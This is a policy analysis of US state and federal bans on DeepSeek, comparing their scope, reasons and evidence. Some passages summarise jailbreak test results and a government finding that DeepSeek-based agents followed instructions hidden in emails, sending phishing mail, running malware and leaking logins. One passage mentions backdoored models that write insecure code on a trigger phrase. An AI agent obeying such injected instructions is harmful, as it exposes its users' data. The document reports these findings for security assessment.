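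CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its tests. Part of its job is to assess how American AI compares with that of rival countries, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But presentation cannot explain a gap of 86 percentage points, and a newer test outside government found a similar weakness. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model 98–100% of the time.

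Even so, a single success rate is a crude measure. Conley and Chang (2026) warned in *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco study of closed models from leading developers, that results from single prompts may not be enough to base security decisions on. When they also tested attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the models' ranking changed.

These percentages don't measure whether data reaches Beijing. In a jailbreak test, the researcher plays a user who wants a harmful answer, and the score measures how often the model gives one. Where the user's text goes depends on who runs the server. A copy of R1 on a laptop with no internet connection would be just as easy to jailbreak but would send nothing to China. DeepSeek would still store everything users typed if a model that refused every harmful request ran on its servers.

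Youngkin said the ban was meant to protect the state's systems and the data in them, but the Cisco result does little to support a ban on those grounds. A state might reasonably cite the result as a reason to keep the model off a public website, where a visitor could easily jailbreak it and use it to write malware.

### The objection from open weights

A department that runs R1's weights on an American server does not use DeepSeek's login page, phone app or database, so the China Mobile code, the missing encryption and the exposed database do not affect it. NowSecure, which urged organisations to remove the app, similarly suggested that they run the model themselves or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft.

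The US government has also run DeepSeek's open weights on cloud servers. CAISI did so for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026. It found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models but cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. In the 2025 evaluation, a comparable American model had been cheaper than DeepSeek's best, so a state that bans the weights as well as the app now gives up more than it would have a year earlier.

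However, CAISI's 2025 evaluation includes one result that supports a wider ban. CAISI tested agents, which are models that can use other software, for example to read email or open files. An attacker can hide instructions in an email to try to make an agent follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

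If the revenue department let a DeepSeek agent sort its inbox, a fraudster's email might get the agent to send taxpayers' files to the fraudster. This could happen as easily on an American server as on a Chinese one, because the danger comes from the model's weak defences, not the company's location. The department could avoid it by using the model only to summarise documents, with no power to send anything. A rule against DeepSeek agents with access to private files would address this risk more precisely than a ban on all use of the weights.

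CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The problem is a good reason not to rely on DeepSeek's models for a briefing on Taiwan, wherever they run, but it doesn't put anyone's data at risk.

### Whether Chinese authorities have obtained the data

None of the research that Youngkin cited shows a Chinese agency obtaining an American user's data, and neither does the later evidence. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a critical report on DeepSeek. The Governor of Louisiana summarised its findings as covert propaganda and "the transfer of Americans’ personal data to China" when he announced his own state's ban. But DeepSeek's privacy policy already said that the company stored data in China, and proof that a Chinese agency had obtained it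 would have to show what happened to the data after it arrived.

The same month, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcengine's operating company in Beijing. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped doing so on 10 April. This finding was more serious than NowSecure's, because NowSecure had seen only device data going to Volcengine. But it concerned users in South Korea, and the recipient was part of ByteDance rather than a government agency. CAISI's main findings in 2025 did not cover how the hosted service handled data.

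This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Researchers can watch data leave a phone, but they cannot see who reads it on a server in China, and Chinese law requires companies to keep secret any help they give intelligence agencies. If an agency had demanded DeepSeek's chat records, the public would be more likely to learn of it from a leak or a foreign intelligence service than from a test of the app.

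The risk comes mainly from where DeepSeek stores the data and from Chinese agencies' power to demand it. Youngkin's order mentions neither, though together they are a stronger reason to ban the hosted service than any of the four findings he cites.

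## New York, Iowa, Louisiana and the federal order: how the bans differ

*These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025), in the trade magazine StateTech, lists 12 states that had barred DeepSeek from state devices by mid-April 2025. Louisiana followed in October. Of the 13 states, New York and Kansas had Democratic governors at the time, and the other 11 had Republican ones.

| Date in 2025 | State | Who acted, and how | Products named | What the ban covers |
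|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Texas | Governor, through the prohibited technologies list | DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8 and three trading apps (26 more names in 2026) | State devices, and personal devices used for state work |
| 10 February | New York | Governor, by announcement | DeepSeek | Devices and networks run by the state IT office |
| 11 February | Virginia | Governor, by executive order | DeepSeek | State devices and state Wi-Fi |
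| 19 February | Iowa | Governor, by directive | DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8 | State devices |
| March | South Dakota | Governor and state IT agency, under a 2023 executive order | DeepSeek, RedNote | State devices and contractors |
| 5 March | Nebraska | Governor, by executive order | Software from affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party | State devices and networks |
| March | Tennessee | Governor | DeepSeek, Manus | State devices |
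| 6 March | Arkansas | Governor | DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8 | State devices |
| 21 March | Oklahoma | State chief information officer, at the governor's request | DeepSeek | State devices |
| 26 March | Alabama | Governor, by memo | DeepSeek, Manus and "similar harmful technologies" | State agencies |
| 8 April | Kansas | Legislature, by a law the governor signed | DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models | State devices and networks |
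| By April | North Dakota | State IT agency, by a technical block | DeepSeek | State devices |
| 13 October | Louisiana | Governor, by executive order | "Free" AI tools from hostile governments, such as DeepSeek | Schools, colleges and state agencies |

Lists like StateTech's contain mistakes. StateTech says New York's ban covers any government device or network, which is too broad. It calls Manus, an AI agent, "Alibaba-owned", but the start-up Butterfly Effect developed it. It also dates Tennessee's ban on Manus to 6 March, the day Manus launched, which is probably too early. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* describes a ban on all state networks, while Youngkin's order mentions only wireless ones.

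There is no clear sign of a new state ban in 2026, though Texas greatly extended its list that January.

Kansas is the only state in the table whose legislature wrote the ban. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) noted that lawmakers had taken the lead there and in Georgia, where a similar bill, SB 104, was pending in February 2025. A law is harder to undo than an order because the legislature has to repeal it, whereas a future governor of Iowa could end that state's ban with a memo.

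Some officials acted only for their own offices. Montana's attorney general and Pennsylvania's treasurer barred DeepSeek from their departments' devices, but neither had authority over the rest of the state government. StateTech also reports that attorneys general from 21 states urged Congress to pass the federal bill that Gottheimer and LaHood had introduced, though those states did not necessarily have bans of their own.

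### New York and its state university

New York Governor Kathy Hochul's ban bars people from downloading DeepSeek's app on devices and networks managed by the state's Office of Information Technology Services. She cited foreign surveillance and censorship, and said that DeepSeek could be used to "harvest user data and steal technology secrets".

Of these reasons, surveillance and data harvesting fit a ban on the app. Censorship fits less well because it concerns the model's answers, which are much the same wherever the model runs. The worry about technology secrets is sensible, but a state's most valuable ones are probably in its university laboratories, and Hochul's ban did not cover the state university.

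In a memo to campus technology and research chiefs, the State University of New York (SUNY) acknowledged that the state's ban did not formally apply to its devices but told its state-operated campuses to follow the same policy. It strongly recommended that community colleges do so too. Researchers can still use DeepSeek with advance approval from two campus officials. The vice president of research must confirm that the project needs it, and the chief information security officer must make sure that it won't endanger campus systems.

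The memo refers only to "DeepSeek AI", so a researcher who wants to run R1 offline seems to need both approvals, though the second should be easy to get.

SUNY also told campuses to warn people against entering sensitive university information into any AI tool the campus has not authorised, and gave ChatGPT and Copilot as examples. This rule protects data better than a ban on one app, because an employee who can't open DeepSeek may paste sensitive files into another chatbot that nobody has checked.

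Dru Rai, New York's chief information officer, said in GovTech's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?* that the state's ban was consistent with a general AI policy for state agencies that Hochul had ordered more than a year earlier. If that policy already barred staff from entering confidential records into unapproved chatbots, the ban mainly gave IT staff a reason to block DeepSeek.

### Named apps, broad categories and propaganda

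Iowa's ban is the simplest. On 19 February 2025, Governor Kim Reynolds told the state's Department of Management to add DeepSeek, RedNote and Lemon8 to her 2022 TikTok ban. Because the ban names specific apps, IT staff know exactly what to delete, but it leaves out other Chinese chatbots, such as Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Texas took a year to close the same gap in its own list.

Governor Jim Pillen of Nebraska instead barred all applications, software and platforms that affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party created or own. Nebraska doesn't need to update its ban whenever a Chinese company releases a chatbot, but somebody has to decide which companies are affiliates. DeepSeek had no state investors in March 2025, so an official who called it an affiliate would have had to rely on the party's power over Chinese companies in general.

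Alabama banned both specific apps and a broader category. Governor Kay Ivey's memo named DeepSeek and Manus and added "similar harmful technologies", which lets agencies act on a new product without waiting for another memo. But that phrase is much less clear than a list of names about what employees may install.

Jim Coyle, an executive at the security company Lookout, suggested a different approach in GovTech. His company had found that millions of apps communicate with servers in China, and he thought that governments should block such traffic rather than single out one or two famous apps. "But we're not up in arms about Temu," he said, and he suspected that politics played a part in the bans. (Texas has since listed Temu's owner.)

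A rule based on where data goes would fit the data-security argument well. It would cover DeepSeek's hosted service and Kimi but allow a copy of R1 on an American server. Lookout sells security products, so Coyle has an interest in a broader approach. A university with research partners in China would need many exceptions, and a block on Chinese addresses would miss an American company that forwards its customers' text to DeepSeek. Still, I think it is a better starting point than a list of names.

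Ivey's memo also cited propaganda, a concern that CAISI's tests partly support. The risk is small for most state work, because a summary of a road contract, for example, is unlikely to mention Taiwan.

### Louisiana's schools and "free" tools

Propaganda is a better reason for a ban in schools. A pupil writing an essay on modern Chinese history could easily ask a question that DeepSeek answers misleadingly, and may not know enough to notice. Governor Jeff Landry's executive order of 13 October 2025 applies to Louisiana's schools and colleges as well as its agencies, and his office put protecting students first when it announced the order.

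The data-security argument is as weak for pupils as for Virginia's students, though pupils might tell a chatbot private things about themselves and their families. A ban on school devices would also do little about the phones pupils use at home.

According to the announcement, the order bans "free AI tools created and operated by hostile foreign governments". It doesn't explain what counts as free. DeepSeek's app is free, but the company charges software developers for its programming interface, and both send text to its servers. If the ban covers only free tools, a college could pay for access to DeepSeek and send the same student records to China. The college might get a contract, but that would not protect the records from a demand by Chinese intelligence agencies.

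Read literally, the words "created and operated" would exclude DeepSeek, the one product that Landry's office names, because DeepSeek is a company rather than a government. Landry plainly meant to include it. A copy of R1 that a Louisiana university runs itself is harder to classify, because it is free and Chinese-made but the university operates it. The announcement's wording seems to exclude such copies.

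### The federal order of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The order became public on 19 October, a day before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Mullin's letter almost certainly dates from July, although *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives the date as 26 June. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, says it was released on 24 July, and KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters story, also refers to a July memo.

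Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed to keep risky suppliers out of government systems. Unlike a governor, he could not simply announce a ban. Under the act, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, studies a supplier and may recommend an exclusion and removal order. The council set out its procedures in a formal rule (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021).

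The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to argue against a recommendation and can challenge an order in a federal appeals court. None of the governors had to give DeepSeek such a hearing.

The government had rarely used this power. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order in September 2025, against the software company Acronis, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). That order also barred contractors from supplying Acronis products to covered agencies whenever they signed or modified a contract.

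Mullin's order applies to 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, according to ChinaTechNews's *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order exempts the agencies' national security systems and leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek. The order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and watch for data leaving their systems until removal is complete.

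### The reasons and the unpublished evidence

Mullin gave mostly the same reasons as the states had for their bans, including the Chinese authorities' power over data stored in China. He warned that federal employees' prompts could give China "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. His sources included DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House committee's report and NowSecure's study of the iPhone app, all public in 2025.

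These reasons apply to the hosted service. Only one of the risks he lists clearly applies to open weights run on an American server: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

A weights file consists mainly of numbers, so ordinary malware would be more likely to hide in the accompanying software, which technicians can inspect. A developer could also train a model to behave badly, such as by writing insecure code, when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Testers could easily miss this because they would have to guess the phrase. But Mullin wrote only that the models "may" contain such flaws, and the published reasons give no example.

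He also relied on the Council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", which the government has not published. This evidence might show that a Chinese agency had obtained Americans' data or that DeepSeek had tampered with a model, but it might equally repeat the public reasons in more detail. Outsiders can't tell, so the order is weak evidence that the government knows of something worse than it has made public. It does show that officials from several agencies examined the company and thought the risk justified a ban, which is more scrutiny than most of the state bans are known to have had.

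### Third-party products

The federal order goes furthest in restricting other companies' software. Agencies must remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" as well as DeepSeek's own. The Treasury, for example, would have to remove even an American firm's tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, or ask for an exception.

The phrase is also vague. It clearly covers a tool that contains a DeepSeek model, but it might also cover a model that another company trained on R1's outputs, or a program whose developer used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects third-party products to be hard to track. An agency can find DeepSeek's app on a phone in seconds, but it would have to ask each software seller which models its products use, and a seller can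 change models overnight.

No state ban in the table clearly goes this far. Texas comes closest because it lists DeepSeek as a developer, so a strict reading might cover DeepSeek's model inside another company's product. Virginia bars DeepSeek's own applications. Nebraska's ban covers software that party affiliates created or own, so it excludes an American firm's tool. The Kansas law could apply to some of these tools if "use" of a Chinese model includes use through another company's software.

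The federal rule may affect states anyway, because a firm that removes DeepSeek's model to keep its federal customers will probably not maintain a separate version for Nebraska.

There is a good argument for covering third-party products that send text to DeepSeek, since users can't see it happening. A rule that bans sending government data to DeepSeek's servers and requires sellers to disclose whether their products do so would address this. The wider federal rule makes sense only if the weights themselves are dangerous. The public evidence for this is strongest for agents with access to private files, because CAISI found that attackers could easily hijack the agents.

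### Exceptions

Agencies may ask CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to grant an exception if they have a "compelling justification", such as work they could not otherwise do. They must also describe other ways to reduce the risk. Johnson reported that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but the order, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, gives them 60 days from the date of issue. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public knew of the order.

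The federal order's published terms don't appear to include a general exception for security research like the one in the federal TikTok law. As a result, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, may now need CISA's permission to test the next DeepSeek model on government systems. Texas and SUNY handle research better because both already have a procedure for approving it.

### China's response

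On 20 October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The headline of Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026) attributes this reply to DeepSeek, but the company had not responded to a request for comment.

In Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called national security a cover for suppressing Chinese companies and demanded that the United States revoke the order. The ministry also argued that China protects data through its Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law, and that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate.

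Neither assurance is convincing, given the Cybersecurity Law's duty to help state security and the South Korean privacy regulator's findings about DeepSeek.

The charge of discrimination is stronger. Johnson notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer named in the order, although American officials have raised similar concerns about Moonshot and Alibaba. If the order is meant to protect data, it makes little sense to remove a DeepSeek model from an American server while leaving Moonshot's hosted Kimi service off the list. But this inconsistency doesn't show that Mullin wanted to hold back a competitor, since naming every Chinese developer would have hurt China's AI industry more. He also didn't cite distillation, and the joint advisory that accused DeepSeek of it came out on 8 September, more than six weeks after he issued the order.

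### Trump's order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considers burdensome. It set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and directed officials to draft a bill that would override many such laws. The bill is supposed to exempt states' own "procurement and use of AI", which would include a ban on DeepSeek on state devices.

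This exemption applies to the proposed bill, not to the lawsuits, so the Justice Department could in theory still challenge a state ban. It has little reason to, because the federal government now has a stricter ban, and a state that chooses software for its own employees isn't regulating what anyone else uses.

### Use by state employees and compliance

No public data shows how many state employees used DeepSeek before the bans or what they typed into it. The app was only three weeks old when Abbott acted, so the number may have been small despite its popularity. ChinaTechNews also found no public disclosure that federal agencies had been running DeepSeek in their systems before the federal order, and the Commerce Department and the Navy had already barred it from their devices.

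Evidence of compliance is almost as thin. SUNY, the Texas A&M System and several Virginia universities told staff to stop using DeepSeek, and some blocked it on their networks. This shows that institutions passed the rule on, but not that people followed it. The written confirmations that Youngkin required from Virginia's agencies would be the obvious place to look for more evidence.

A state IT agency could easily count how many of the phones it manages had the app on the day of the ban, and check its network records to see how often people still try to reach DeepSeek's website. These counts would miss personal phones on mobile data, but most of the bans don't cover those phones.
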